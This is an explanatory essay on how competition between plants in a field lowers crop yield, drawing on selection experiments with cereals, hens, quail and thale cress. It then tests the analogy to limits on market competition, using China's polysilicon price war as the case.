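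Longer simulations showed that selection between fields and relatedness within them are both necessary. When plants grew close together and each field kept its own seed, they evolved to be tall and low-yielding, even in fields founded by a single seed. Plants in those fields were closely related, but a productive field contributed no more seed to the next generation than a poor one, so competing less brought no advantage. Biernaskie's assumption about dispersal rules out this problem.

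The other two methods failed when each field started from too many different seeds. Every field then had much the same mix of tall and short plants, so choosing the best field hardly changed the next generation. Meanwhile, tall plants still gained at the expense of short ones within each field. Fréville and colleagues likewise conclude that selection among fields is necessary but not sufficient for restraint to evolve.

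At some spacings, the outcome also depended on the population's starting height, with short populations staying short and tall ones staying tall. Montazeaud and colleagues therefore wonder whether breeders could have shortened wheat as much without dwarfing genes from Asia, using only the tall varieties available in Europe and the United States.

The model also fits the early history of cereals. For most of that history, farmers chose plants for their individual qualities and mixed the grain before sowing, so relatedness was low and there was little selection among fields. Most cereals became taller during domestication and stayed at least that tall until the end of the nineteenth century. The University of Sheffield's *Early farming unintentionally bred highly competitive "warrior" wheat, study finds* reports that early cultivated wheats were significantly stronger competitors than their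 wild ancestors, a change that took 1,000 to 2,000 years. Competition may not explain all of the increase in height, since farmers may also have wanted tall plants for their chaff or to suppress weeds.

### Hens that share a cage

The best-known experiment on selecting groups used hens, not plants. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes the experiment, which began in 1982 with White Leghorns, a breed of laying hen. Muir caged daughters of the same father together in groups of nine, and kept or rejected each family as a group based on how well its members survived and laid. A hen that laid well by bullying its sisters could therefore lower its own chance of becoming a parent.

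| Yearly figures | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days alive | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |
| Total weight of eggs per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Longer survival explains most of the extra eggs. If the hens had lived for 348 days but kept laying at the old rate, each would have produced about 180 eggs, roughly twice the original number. The rest came from faster laying.

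Muir also kept an unselected line of hens in single-bird cages, where 9.1% died in the sixth generation. Selected hens in shared cages therefore survived about as well as hens with no cage-mates to attack them. This comparison does not show how many unselected hens would have died in shared cages that year. Changing conditions could have contributed to the fall from 68%, because cannibalism depends heavily on factors such as lighting and crowding. Ellen and colleagues report a 20% difference in survival between hens of the same generation kept at two locations.

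Later comparisons make it unlikely that conditions explain the whole improvement. Craig and Muir (1996) compared selected hens from the seventh generation with unselected and commercial hens, in cages of one and of twelve, all with untrimmed beaks. Ellen and colleagues report that in shared cages the selected hens of that generation had significantly better plumage than either of the other lines, which suggests that they pecked one another less. When Muir's team selected hens individually from the same original population, survival got worse.

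### A test of relatedness in quail

Muir's hens were half-sisters, so the experiment could not separate the effect of selecting by group from that of relatedness within the group. In *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) separated the two effects by changing only which birds lived together. They bred two lines of quail for body weight at 43 days, using the same statistical method to choose the parents. In one line, each cage held 16 birds with the same father, while in the other, no two birds in a cage shared a father.

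The researchers measured progress in steps of about a fifth of a generation. Birds from the family cages gained 1.30 grams per step. Birds from the mixed cages gained 0.13 grams, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Deaths from fighting and cannibalism were lower in the family cages, at 6.6% compared with 8.5%.

The study's genetic estimates help explain the tenfold difference. They imply that genes adding 1 gram to a quail's own weight reduced the weight of each of its 15 cage-mates by about 0.05 grams on average, or about 0.73 grams in total. Choosing birds for genes that helped their own growth would therefore have raised the flock's weight by only about 0.27 grams for each gram those birds gained. In a family cage, a bird with genes that harmed its cage-mates tended to live with relatives that carried the same genes. Those relatives reduced its weight and each other's, which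 made it less likely to become a parent.

The parents in this experiment were individual birds, not whole cages. A breeder can therefore select against harmful competition while still choosing individuals, provided that relatives live together and the breeder considers the relatives' performance too. This also leads to less inbreeding than keeping or discarding whole families, because more families contribute to the next generation.

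Results under commercial conditions have been weaker. Ellen and colleagues describe a trial in which breeders housed laying hens individually and selected among them by how long their relatives survived in family cages. The line selected for long survival outlived an unselected line by 13 days in the first generation and 19 days in the sixth, but died 12 days sooner in the fifth. The breeders had to mate the hens before they knew how long most of the relatives would live, so they could not select strongly.

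### Looking for restraint in existing plants

Wuest and colleagues developed a method for finding gene variants that make plants do better among their own kind than expected from their success against other plants. The method doesn't require a list of suspect traits or many generations of selection.

The researchers tested it on 98 natural genotypes of thale cress in 2,134 pots. Each genotype grew in a small pot with a plant of its own genotype, and in other pots with each of ten "tester" genotypes. Vigorous genotypes tended to grow well in both settings, so the researchers fitted a curve relating growth beside the testers to growth beside the same genotype. A genotype above the curve grew better with its own kind than its general vigour predicted, which helps to distinguish plants that compete less from plants that are merely weak.

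The researchers then searched the plants' DNA for differences associated with distance from the curve. One region stood out and accounted for about a quarter of the variation. They had not found it when they analysed growth in pure stands and growth beside the testers separately, so a breeder looking only at plot yields in this population would probably have missed it.

To check the result, the researchers grew six genotypes with the apparently cooperative variant and seven of similar size without it, each in pure stands at three densities. At the highest density, with 25 plants in a pot 8 centimetres across, the genotypes with the variant produced 15% more growth above ground than those without it, whereas in the original mixtures they had produced 4% less. Their root-to-shoot ratio was also about 19% lower, which fits the idea that they used fewer resources to compete for soil.

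The variant occurred in 18% of the wider collection, which is surprisingly common for one that should lose to more competitive types. Disease is probably the reason, since plants with the variant more often resisted one strain of downy mildew, and the region includes a gene involved in plant defences. Further evidence came by accident, when a root parasite infected an experiment that paired nearly identical plants with and without the variant. Plants with the variant lost to competitive neighbours in the two sets with little disease, as expected, but won in the set that suffered most.

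Disease also makes the 15% harder to interpret. Infections can spread easily in crowded pots, so some of the extra growth could have come from better disease resistance rather than restraint. In *Discovering cooperative traits in crop plants*, a commentary on the study, Dudley (2022) notes that the usual tragedy-of-the-commons model assumes that competition is the main interaction among plants. The spread of disease can matter too.

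The study also measured leaves and stems in a laboratory plant, not grain in a crop. But it shows that useful restraint can persist in ordinary plants for unrelated reasons, and that researchers can find it without first knowing which trait causes it. Wuest and colleagues compare it to the dwarfing gene in rice, which came from Dee-geo-woo-gen, a variety with only average yields in the tropics.

### When the group's score rewards harm

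Selecting groups does not always produce restraint. Some biologists had argued that groups in nature evolve to limit their own breeding so that they do not exhaust their food. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade selected whole populations of flour beetles by the number of beetles in them. When he selected the smallest populations, however, their numbers stayed low partly because the beetles ate one another.

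The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has used this case to warn against expecting selection among groups to produce pleasant results. *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, a comment on a discussion forum, replies that it does not matter how a population stays small, because a small population spares its food supply whether its members breed less or eat one another. This is a fair defence of the claim that selection can act on groups, but it also implies that a group can meet its target through fiercer conflict among its members, which is the point that matters for breeding.

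Wade's target allowed this because cannibalism directly lowers the number of beetles. Muir's targets had the opposite effect because hens that attacked their cage-mates reduced both survival and egg production. Grain yield is like Muir's targets because it falls when the plants in a plot compete harder. Selecting groups therefore favours restraint only if competition within a group worsens the score used to select it.

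Selecting individuals to benefit a group can also have the opposite effect. Ellen and colleagues cite another of Wade's results, in which selecting individuals for larger populations produced a smaller population in the next generation.

### Whether breeding opposes natural selection

Donald described the design of a weakly competitive crop plant as "almost diametrically opposed to natural selection". Weiner agrees and calls high-yielding crops "impaired" compared with wild plants. On this view, natural selection acts mostly on individuals because there are many more individuals than groups. A selfish type can spread within a group even if it makes the group more likely to die out. Breeders can do better than natural selection because they keep or discard whole plots.

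Biernaskie argues that breeding imitates kin selection, a kind of natural selection that already happens among relatives. In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a trait that harms an individual can spread if it helps relatives enough, because they tend to carry the same genes. When a plant breeder fills a plot with one genotype, the plants are very closely related, and a weak competitor is well adapted to those conditions. Montazeaud and colleagues take a similar view and use kin selection to work out how breeders should handle seed.

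The mathematics does not favour either side. Subtracting the cost of competing from the gain gives (1 − z)/z − R/z. The same quantity can be written as

−R + (1 − R) × (1 − z)/z

Here −R is selection among groups, which always works against competitiveness, and the rest is selection within groups, which favours it. With four unrelated plants at a competitiveness of 0.2, both versions equal 2.75. Group selection and kin selection are therefore two ways of dividing the same total, and relatedness determines the weight of each level.

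Both descriptions of breeding can therefore be right. Breeders oppose the selection that acted on the crops' ancestors, if those plants mostly grew among unrelated neighbours, and imitate the selection that would act on plants growing among close relatives. Weiner's description also covers changes that kin selection does not explain. Crops have lost some of their defences against herbivores and tolerance of poor conditions, and can do without them because farmers supply protection and nutrients.

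The kin-selection view matters when breeders decide how to form groups. Other researchers have proposed comparing groups earlier in breeding, while the offspring of a new cross still differ from one another. Biernaskie warns that those differences would obscure the comparison, and recommends quickly producing uniform lines before comparing any plots. Montazeaud and colleagues add that plants need to be alike only in the genes that affect competition. A field could therefore keep some of the benefits of diversity by combining varieties that have the same height and similar root growth but resist different diseases.

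Biernaskie's most distinctive proposal is a "colonial" ideotype, which uses cooperation that natural selection has already produced within a single plant. A wheat plant's stems share the same genes, so natural selection favours stems that work together for the plant's total seed output, and they can do this by sharing resources and not competing with one another. Instead of Donald's dense crop of single stems, Biernaskie suggests fewer plants, each with many stems and room to spread. Because neighbouring plants would compete less, farmers might also find it easier to grow different varieties together.

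The evidence on yield is mixed. In soybeans, an unbranched type sown densely produced more than a branching type sown thinly. Some wheat trials suggest the opposite, including those that led Fischer to reconsider wide spacing. Even if the stems of a widely spaced plant cooperate, the plant may still inherit taller stems and more root than the field needs. A plant with many spreading stems would also compete strongly wherever plants were sown too close together, so the design depends on farmers keeping them far enough apart.

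## Whether less competitive plants stay in the field

Breeders stop selecting a variety once they release it. If a farmer then grows different types of plant together and sows part of each harvest, natural selection resumes and tall types tend to spread. Researchers have measured how fast this happens by sowing mixtures, harvesting everything and resowing a sample without choosing among the plants.

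### Short rice beside tall rice

Kawano and Tanaka (1967), in *Studies on the competitive Ability of Rice Plant in Population*, measured competition between two rice varieties over a single season at IRRI. They grew Peta, the tall parent of IR8, and Taichung Native-1, a short rice from Taiwan, in pure stands and in plots where the two alternated in a chessboard pattern.

| Nitrogen added per hectare | Variety | Yield in a pure stand (tonnes per hectare) | Change in yield per plant in the mixture |
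|---|---|---|---|
| None | Peta (tall) | 4.11 | +21% |
| None | Taichung Native-1 (short) | 3.37 | −15% |
| 150 kg | Peta (tall) | 2.79 | +175% |
| 150 kg | Taichung Native-1 (short) | 6.06 | −46% |

Without added nitrogen, Peta yielded more both in pure stands and in the mixture, so natural selection and a farmer would both have favoured it. With nitrogen, the short rice yielded more than twice as much as Peta in pure stands, but less than half as much per plant in the mixture. Adding nitrogen therefore made the short rice worth growing, but also put it at a greater disadvantage beside tall plants.

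The fertilised mixture yielded 5.49 tonnes per hectare, only 9% less than the short rice alone, so a farmer might not notice the problem in the first year. But the tall Peta plants had produced 70% of that grain. Peta's grains are heavier, but each Peta plant still produced about 1.8 times as many seeds as a short one. If that ratio held, the short rice's share would fall from 50% to 36% in the next crop and to about 9% after four harvests, and the yield would fall towards Peta's 2.79 tonnes. This projection is rough because the ratio would change as the mixture did.

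Jennings and de Jesus followed a mixture of five rice varieties, including Taichung Native-1. *Competition Among Wild Rice, Landrace, Improved Cultivar and F1 Hybrid Rice* (Joshi, Gyawali and colleagues, 2017) reports that after a year of propagation, the three short varieties had almost disappeared and two tall, leafy ones dominated. The more a variety yielded when grown alone, the worse it survived in the mixture. The paper also cites a 1957 study of a mixture of three soybeans, in which a poorly adapted, heavily branching type made up 70% of the mixture within five years and a well-adapted variety disappeared.

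Khalifa and Qualset reported a similar result for wheat in 1974. Their short wheat yielded more than a tall one when each was grown alone, but in a mixture of the two, the short wheat's share declined over four generations, and so did the total yield.

A short variety can survive in a mixture, depending on what else is growing there. In a second experiment, Kawano and Tanaka grew Taichung Native-1 with two other rices that take about as long to mature. Its stems were much shorter than one rival's and about as short as the other's, yet it was the strongest competitor of the three and also yielded the most in pure stands. It produced the most grain-bearing stems, which probably helped it compete against its neighbours.

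### Wheat populations that grew taller

Mixtures of two or five varieties are simpler than the populations that some breeders hope to grow as crops. In a composite cross, breeders cross many varieties, pool the offspring and let them evolve in the field. They hope natural selection will adapt the population to local conditions at little cost.

Knapp, Döring and colleagues followed ten generations of wheat populations descended from 20 varieties (*Natural Selection Towards Wild-Type in Composite Cross Populations of Winter Wheat*, 2020). They grew the populations at two organic and two conventional sites in southern England, with roughly 32,000 plants at each site. Every year they pooled the seed from each site and resowed a sample, without choosing which plants it came from.

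The two main dwarfing genes changed most, and their tall versions became more common at all four sites by more than chance alone would explain. By the third year the populations were almost 10 centimetres taller than the average of their parents. Across 28 genetic markers, the gene versions that added height tended to spread (correlation 0.56), but they were associated with lower yield when the researchers grew the parent varieties in pure stands (correlation −0.70).

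The genetic changes were similar at all the sites, even though the conventional ones yielded around 9.5 tonnes per hectare and the organic ones 5.3. Knapp and colleagues conclude that the wheat was adapting mainly to growing among plants unlike itself and hardly at all to the conditions at each site.

Competition for light may not be the only thing that puts short plants at a disadvantage. The dwarfing genes also slow a seedling's emergence, which would hold short plants back even if height did not matter. The study also did not track whether the populations' yields fell. Its evidence for a yield loss comes from the parent varieties, which differ in many genes besides those for height.

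The change was slower than in Jennings and de Jesus's rices, and none of the gene versions disappeared in ten generations. But Knapp and colleagues cite another wheat population in which one dwarfing gene fell from a frequency of about a third to near extinction in 17 generations.

Breeders could try to prevent this by removing the tall versions of the main dwarfing genes before they release a population. Knapp and colleagues doubt that this would end the competition, because many other genes also affect height. A breeder who made the population uniform for all of these genes would lose much of the diversity that was the reason for growing a population.

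### Barley populations that yielded more

The best-known opposing evidence comes from Davis, California. *An Evolutionary Plant Breeding Method* (Suneson, 1956) describes four barley populations grown there for 12 to 29 generations without deliberate selection. Each came from crosses among 9 to 31 varieties. All four at first yielded well below the standard variety but ended close to it.

In its early generations, the oldest population yielded 68% as much as the variety Atlas. By 1951–55 it yielded slightly more than Atlas 46, an improved version of Atlas. Weather and the change in comparison variety could have affected those figures. Suneson could run a better-controlled test with two other populations because seed from their early generations was still alive, and he could grow it in the same years as seed from ten or more generations later.

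| Barley grown in 1952–54 | Early generation (bushels per acre) | Later generation (bushels per acre) |
|---|---|---|
| Composite Cross V | 46.5 | 54.7 |
| Composite Cross XII | 46.8 | 56.7 |
| Atlas 46, for comparison | 54.0 | 54.0 |

Natural selection had raised yields by 18% and 21%, so it does not always lower them. The results may have differed from those for the English wheat because the starting populations differed. Crosses among very different barleys produce many plants that are poorly suited to the site, and Suneson reports a very high proportion of poor lines in the early generations. Such plants yield little whatever grows beside them, so eliminating them helps the whole field. Most of the English wheat's parents were successful varieties or the parents of successful varieties, so that population probably had fewer very poor plants to eliminate. It also carried dwarfing genes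 with a large effect on height.

Suneson's own selections suggest that natural selection had not made the highest-yielding barleys common. He picked 50 plants from the twentieth generation of the oldest population and tested their offspring. One line outyielded Atlas 46 in each of seven years, by 37% on average. He also found three lines from the twenty-fourth generation that averaged 56% more, although the population as a whole yielded only about as much as Atlas 46. Why the better lines had not become common is unknown, but weak competitive ability is one possible reason. Suneson had written in 1949 that growing a mixed population in bulk would not necessarily preserve the highest-yielding types.

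Weedon and Finckh (2021), in *Response of Wheat Composite Cross Populations to Disease and Climate Variation*, followed unselected populations of winter wheat over 13 generations and also found that they performed about as well as modern varieties. Both the populations and their parents suited farming with few inputs, where height and vigour reduce yield less, as the unfertilised plots of Peta show.

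### Stronger competitors in the first wheat fields

Early farmers ran a much longer version of the same experiment without intending to, by resowing part of each mixed harvest in crowded fields.

Shan, Gómez-Fernández and Evers (2026), in *Evolution of competitiveness during wheat domestication*, tested whether domestication made wheat more competitive. People domesticated wheat at least three times, from different wild species, and in all three cases the early domesticated wheats were stronger competitors than their wild relatives. Because all three cases gave the same result, it is unlikely to be an accident of one lineage.

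*Domestication effects on wheat morphology and production* (Shan, 2023), an earlier write-up of that comparison, describes the set-up. Each pot had one wild or domesticated plant in the centre, with 0, 1, 4, 9 or 21 plants of the other type around it. As the number of neighbours rose, weight and the number of side shoots fell more steeply in the wild central plants than in the domesticated ones. Some wild plants with 21 domesticated neighbours never grew more than a single stem and had not flowered by harvest. Shan used one strain of each species and harvested before the grain had formed, so the experiment measured growth but not seed production.

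The 1,000 to 2,000 years often quoted for this change is an archaeological estimate of the minimum time domestication took. The experiments compared plants from before and after, so they do not show how quickly competitiveness rose within that period.

According to the University of Sheffield, steeper leaves contributed most to the early wheats' advantage in the computer model, because they helped young plants grow above their neighbours. But in modern maize and wheat, upright leaves reduce shading, so the effect of leaf angle on neighbours probably depends on the plant's height and leaf size.

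Shan and colleagues also compared wild, traditional and modern durum wheats. Traditional wheats again competed more strongly than wild ones, but modern breeding had reversed the trend, mainly through smaller leaves and shorter stems. *Unravelling the impact of domestication on competitive ability in durum wheat*, by Lemoine, Violle and colleagues, reports less of a reversal. The team grew 39 durum wheats alone and beside a standard neighbour. The neighbour reduced the weight of all the domesticated groups, including modern varieties, less than it reduced the weight of the wild wheats.

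The two results conflict less than they appear to. Lemoine and colleagues measured how well a plant tolerates a neighbour, not how much it harms one. They also stopped before flowering, when much of the difference in stem length had yet to appear. Modern durum wheat may well compete less strongly than early farmers' wheats but still tolerate crowding better than wild plants do.

### How farmers keep a variety pure

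Most modern cereal fields contain a single variety, so they do not gradually revert to tall plants. Wheat, barley and rice mainly fertilise themselves, so a uniform variety produces uniform offspring. As long as the field stays pure, it contains no taller type that could spread, and every plant's neighbours are its closest possible relatives.

Taller plants can still get into the field through seed of another variety left in a drill or combine harvester, grain spilled the year before, or occasionally pollen from a neighbouring field. Suppose one plant in a thousand is tall and, as in the rice figures, leaves 1.8 times as many seeds as a short plant. If the farmer keeps resowing the harvest, tall plants will make up less than 2% of the crop after five harvests, about a tenth after eight and half after twelve. They could spread faster than this, since a lone tall plant has only short neighbours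 to shade.

A farmer can therefore start with slightly impure seed and replace it every few years, before the share of tall plants grows large enough to matter. Each replacement returns that share to its starting level. Farmers who grow hybrid maize already buy new seed each season, because seed saved from a hybrid crop grows into varied and usually lower-yielding plants.

Specialist growers still have to keep the original variety pure, so they multiply its seed in separate fields. In certification schemes, inspectors check both the growing crop and samples of the harvested seed. Farmers pay for this work by buying seed that costs more than their own grain, and they come to depend on a supplier.

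Seed growers also walk through their fields and pull out off-types, plants that do not match the variety. This works well for height, because a tall plant in a short field is easy to see. It misses plants that have the right height but oversized roots, which only fresh seed from a pure stock can eliminate. The work is also slow, so it is more practical on a small field of valuable seed than on a whole farm.

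Farmers who can't buy seed can do some of the selecting themselves. Farm Radio International passes on advice from Ronny Coffman, a former breeder at IRRI. Just before the harvest, the farmer picks the best 200 or 300 panicles, the grain-bearing heads of rice, from plants with short, strong stems, then dries them and stores them separately. The stems matter because a farmer who chose by panicle size alone would often pick the strongest competitors.

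### Weeds

Sowing pure seed keeps more competitive plants of the same crop out of the field, but weeds come in from outside, and no breeder selects them to compete less. The farmer still gets grain from light that a short wheat plant leaves to an identical neighbour, but not from light that a weed takes.

Joshi and colleagues measured such losses in Nepal by planting two rice varieties in alternate rows with a wild rice about 170 centimetres tall. Chaite-6, an improved variety only 85 centimetres tall, yielded 58% less than when grown alone. Ratodhan, a traditional variety 120 centimetres tall, yielded 40% less. Both losses are large, but the difference between them is uncertain because there were only two plots of each combination.

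Ranjit and Suwanketnikom (2003), in *Performance and Competitive Ability of Rice Cultivars to Weeds*, compared 11 rice varieties with and without weeding, also in Nepal. Two tall varieties, each a little under 150 centimetres, yielded about as much without weeding as with two rounds of hand weeding. They suggest height as a reason, but it can't be the whole explanation, because another equally tall variety did not do as well. One of the two successful varieties, the traditional Pokhreli Masino, also had the largest leaf area.

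Resistance to weeds can come with a lower yield. In earlier figures for the same varieties, grown from transplanted seedlings, Pokhreli Masino yielded 7.2 tonnes per hectare and the 97-centimetre Manjushree yielded 10.1 tonnes. The two differ in more than height, so the gap of nearly 3 tonnes can't be attributed to weed resistance alone. But it suggests why a farmer who can control weeds by other means would choose the shorter rice.

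A crop may not have to be very tall to keep weeds down. Ranjit and Suwanketnikom cite research that puts the minimum height for rice at about 100 to 115 centimetres. IR8, at around 120 centimetres, was just above that range, while many later varieties are below it.

Herbicides let farmers grow a weakly competitive crop without losing the harvest to weeds. They kill or stunt weeds early, so the crop does not need long stems or spreading leaves to suppress them. But farmers have to buy and apply herbicides every season, and weeds can evolve resistance. Ranjit and Suwanketnikom report that herbicide use was rising in Nepal's intensive rice areas and that growers in many countries had adopted herbicides because of heavy competition from weeds. The need for herbicides or days of hand weeding therefore offsets some of what short varieties save by growing less stem.

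Weedy rice is especially hard to control. Na Chiangmai and Yodmingkhwan (2011) describe it as the product of natural crosses between wild and cultivated rice. It competes strongly, produces many seeds and can lie dormant in the soil. Because it is closely related to the crop, a herbicide that kills it is likely to kill the crop too. Young plants also look much like the crop, so they are hard to weed out by hand.

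The way breeders test varieties has contributed to the problem. Ranjit and Suwanketnikom point out that breeders usually select rice in weed-free plots. Yield in these plots shows how well the plants grow alongside one another, but not how well they would suppress weeds. If breeders left some weeds in the plots, varieties that could not suppress them would yield less and would not be selected. Breeders would probably end up with somewhat taller or leafier plants, which would lose some yield on weed-free land.

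Some researchers are trying to improve weed suppression without going back to tall crops. One possibility is to change when a plant competes. Cousens, Barnett and Rebetzke, who studied wheat and wild oats, argue that researchers should look at how height develops through the season as well as final height. A plant shaded early on can still overtake its neighbour if its stem lengthens sooner or faster. A wheat that covered the ground quickly but stayed short at maturity might therefore suppress young weeds without putting much growth into stems. The *Rht18* wheats, which have longer coleoptiles and cover the ground faster, are a step in that direction, although that trial did not test them against weeds.

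Natural selection may help too. Knapp and colleagues cite a study of wheat populations in which seedlings developed longer and heavier roots under organic but not conventional management. Larger seedling roots could help a wheat plant compete against weeds, but equally against other wheat plants. A breeder would have to compare whole plots, with and without weeds, to find out which effect mattered more.

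### Disease in uniform fields

Genetic uniformity keeps more competitive plants from displacing less competitive ones, but it also exposes a crop to disease. A fungus or virus that can infect one plant in a pure stand can infect all the others. Knapp and colleagues add that farmers grow single genotypes over wide areas, so the same weakness can extend well beyond one field.

Suneson saw the advantage of diversity in the barley trials. Between 1937 and 1955, yields of Atlas and Atlas 46 varied nearly twice as much, relative to their average, as those of the oldest mixed population. In 1951 a severe outbreak of yellow dwarf virus killed 7% of the plants in that population and left another 38% with fewer than 25 seeds per head. Plants descended from the three most resistant parents did better and became more common, so the next generation was more resistant. A pure variety could not have changed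 this way, because it would have had no resistant plants to select. The added resistance seems to have come with a slight loss of yield.

Mixtures of varieties offer some of the same protection. When neighbouring plants resist different diseases, many of the spores from an infected plant land on plants they cannot infect, so the disease spreads more slowly. Mixtures can also reduce lodging. Fréville and colleagues cite barley and rice mixtures in which sturdy varieties held up weaker ones.

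But a mixture again lets tall plants gain at the expense of short ones. Kawano and Tanaka's fertilised mixture yielded more than the average of its two varieties but less than the better one alone. Farmers can limit the problem by choosing varieties of similar height and vigour that differ in disease resistance, as Montazeaud and colleagues suggest. They can also buy or store seed of each variety separately and remix it every year. The stronger competitor may still take more than its share within a season, but farmers send its extra seed to the mill instead of sowing it the next year.

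Sowing a mixture of varieties takes more work than sowing one. Someone has to maintain several pure stocks and blend them, the varieties must ripen at about the same time, and the buyer has to accept mixed grain. The mixture also protects only partly against disease, because a new strain that can infect every variety in it will spread much as it would through a field of one variety.

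## The argument from crops to markets

A forest captures sunlight at much the same rate as a grassland, but it holds its leaves up on tall trunks that take a lot of resources to grow. The biologist Richard Dawkins, in *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009), uses this to contrast an evolved economy with a designed one. A planner would have no tall trees, because a trunk does little except lift one tree's leaves above another's. Dawkins imagines a "Forest of Friendship" whose trees have agreed to stop at 10 feet instead of 100. They would catch the same light with far fewer resources. But the descendants of a single taller mutant would spread, and the agreement would collapse.

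People also find such agreements hard, even though they can foresee the result. Dawkins gives the example of a crowd at a horse race. One person stands up to see better, the person behind has to stand too, and soon everyone is standing with no better view than before. He also compares the trees' pact to a trade union's restrictive practice. Such practices can benefit the members at other people's expense, which matters more for firms than for trees.

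*Wheat and rice fields are “forests of friendship”*, a post on the Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog, replies that a field of semi-dwarf cereals is already a “forest of friendship” because breeders and farmers judge the competition. It adds that the plants' improved traits benefit people, not the individual plants. Breeders imposed reduced competition on the plants, so crops are a precedent for outside control, not for voluntary agreement.

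The post responded to the writer Jag Bhalla, who had used Dawkins's forest in 2012 to attack faith in free markets. In Scientific American's *What Competition in Nature Should Teach Us about Markets*, Bhalla cites a 2008 study which found that drug companies spent 24% of their revenue on marketing and 13% on research. No company can risk withdrawing its sales representatives while its rivals keep theirs. Bhalla therefore wants a neutral body to enforce limits on marketing and put the information doctors need online. He estimates the waste at $62 billion, or 24% of the industry's American revenue of $260 billion. He counts all marketing as waste, though doctors presumably learn from some of it about drugs they would otherwise have missed.

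### Five premises

To get from short wheat to a limit on competition among firms, one has to accept five premises:

1. Some of what rivals spend on competing cancels out.
2. No rival can stop alone.
3. An outsider can tell this spending from useful effort.
4. The outsider can limit it for all the rivals.
5. The outsider aims at the common good.

Proposals to slow AI development rest on the same premises. Each holds reasonably well for cereals, where moderately shortening the plants raised yields by roughly 10% to 20% in many trials and pure seed keeps out taller plants, but the premises are harder to defend for firms.

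### Which spending cancels out

The economist Robert Frank makes the best-known case for the first premise in *The Darwin Economy* (2011). He contrasts the eyesight of hawks with the antlers of elk. Sharper eyesight spread because it helped individual hawks catch prey, and it made hawks as a whole better hunters. Large antlers help a bull elk beat other bulls, but they can weigh more than 40 pounds and slow him down when wolves chase him into the woods. If all antlers shrank by half, the same bulls would win their fights and every bull would escape wolves more easily. Denison draws the same distinction between an efficient enzyme and a long stem.

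Frank thinks better and cheaper products are like the eyesight, while much other spending is like the antlers. He describes the huge signs along a road out of Ithaca, New York, in *Sorry Adam Smith, the Father of Economics is Charles Darwin. Here’s Why*, a 2015 interview with the biologist David Sloan Wilson. A sign works only if it stands out from the signs around it, so each business had a reason to build a bigger one. This is positional competition, where success depends on being ahead of others, so equal efforts cancel out.

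The test for a wasteful trait in plants is what happens once all of them have it. The same test works for firms, but it has to include the effects on their customers. Nobody gains if every shop doubles the size of its sign. But if every shop cuts its prices, customers pay less, even though each shop may end up with the same share of sales as before.

A price war among Chinese makers of polysilicon, the refined silicon used in solar panels, shows how much this matters. *Eight Polysilicon Leaders Propose That No Product Sell Below Cost* (Cai 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes an executive who put the industry's average cost at a little over 40,000 yuan a tonne and the market price at about 30,000. An average producer was therefore selling each tonne for roughly 10,000 yuan less than it cost to make. The executive complained that Chinese firms were in effect subsidising foreign users, since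 nearly half of the demand for solar products came from abroad. That may be a good reason for China to object, but the money went to buyers through lower prices and was not wasted like the growth a plant puts into a tall stem.

Surplus factories are closer to real waste. According to *China Says It Has Too Much Competition* (Sorensen, 2026), China is on course to make five to eight times as many solar panels as it is projected to need domestically. This comparison leaves out exports, so it overstates the surplus.

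Positional spending can also have useful side effects. A reader pointed out in a comment below Frank's essay that someone who bought a top Mercedes in the 1980s to impress the neighbours helped pay for safety features that later spread to ordinary cars.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

A short rice plant among tall ones can do nothing about its position, but a firm that stops advertising can use the savings to cut prices or improve its product. The second premise therefore holds only where customers respond more to the positional spending than to anything else the firm could do with the money.

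In *The Darwin Economy*, a 2011 talk at the Carnegie Council, Frank borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Ice hockey players who were free to choose skated without helmets because seeing and hearing slightly better gave them an edge. Yet the same players would vote in secret ballots, often unanimously, for a rule requiring everyone to wear one.

Even the writer Michael Shermer, one of Frank's main critics, accepts this kind of example. In *Another Fatal Conceit* (2012), he recalls racing bicycles bareheaded, although he would have preferred the protection of a helmet, because wearing one would have made him look odd and might have slowed him slightly. He was relieved when cycling's governing body made helmets compulsory.

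A regulator, unlike a breeder, can use a vote by the competitors as evidence for limiting competition. But the vote is good evidence only if the limit harms other people little. Hockey fans lose almost nothing when players wear helmets, but customers can lose a great deal when firms agree to compete less, which is why competition law treats many such agreements as cartels.

China's polysilicon makers tried to form something like a Forest of Friendship. The six largest, with more than three-quarters of the country's capacity, planned to raise about $7 billion to buy and idle roughly a third of national production. China's competition regulator stopped the plan in January 2026, according to pv magazine's *China's competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry* (2026). The regulator said the firms' earlier measures had already raised prices and squeezed the companies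 that buy polysilicon, and it banned agreements on output, capacity or price. Polysilicon futures fell by 9% one day and 8% the next, which suggests that traders had expected the plan to keep prices up.

The producers had some reason to feel confused, since China's leaders had made it a priority to end "involution", their term for this kind of self-defeating competition. In *China’s solar firms, once deemed too competitive, now face monopoly accusations*, Nurmamat reports that analysts see an "uneasy balance" between that campaign and antimonopoly policy.

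A basic difference between plants and firms is who benefits when they compete less. Short wheat puts less growth into stems and more into grain, which the farmer harvests. When all the firms in an industry compete less, their owners can keep the savings, while the industry can produce less and charge customers more.

### How an outsider would recognise waste

A breeder can judge a plot by weighing its grain, but a regulator has no single measure of an industry's value, which depends on its prices, the quality and variety of what it sells, and products that nobody has invented yet. A regulator also cannot run the same industry twice to compare fierce competition with restraint.

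Regulators therefore use indirect measures, such as whether a firm sells below cost. In August 2026, eight polysilicon producers pledged not to (Zhang 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*). The executive quoted by Cai warned that "cost" could mean cash cost, production cost or full cost, and that the pledge would be empty if each firm could choose its own definition.

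The government tried to settle this a month later. Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026) reports that officials should normally use a firm's own cost of making the product. If they can't calculate it, they should use the industry average, with some allowance below it.

If the minimum price is based on each firm's own cost, an efficient producer can still undercut the others. A minimum based on the industry's average cost would stop the most efficient producers from passing on all of their savings, which is like rejecting a wheat for having a better enzyme. But neither figure measures waste directly. A firm may sell below cost to clear old stock, and another may price well above cost while spending heavily on advertising that only cancels out its rivals' advertising.

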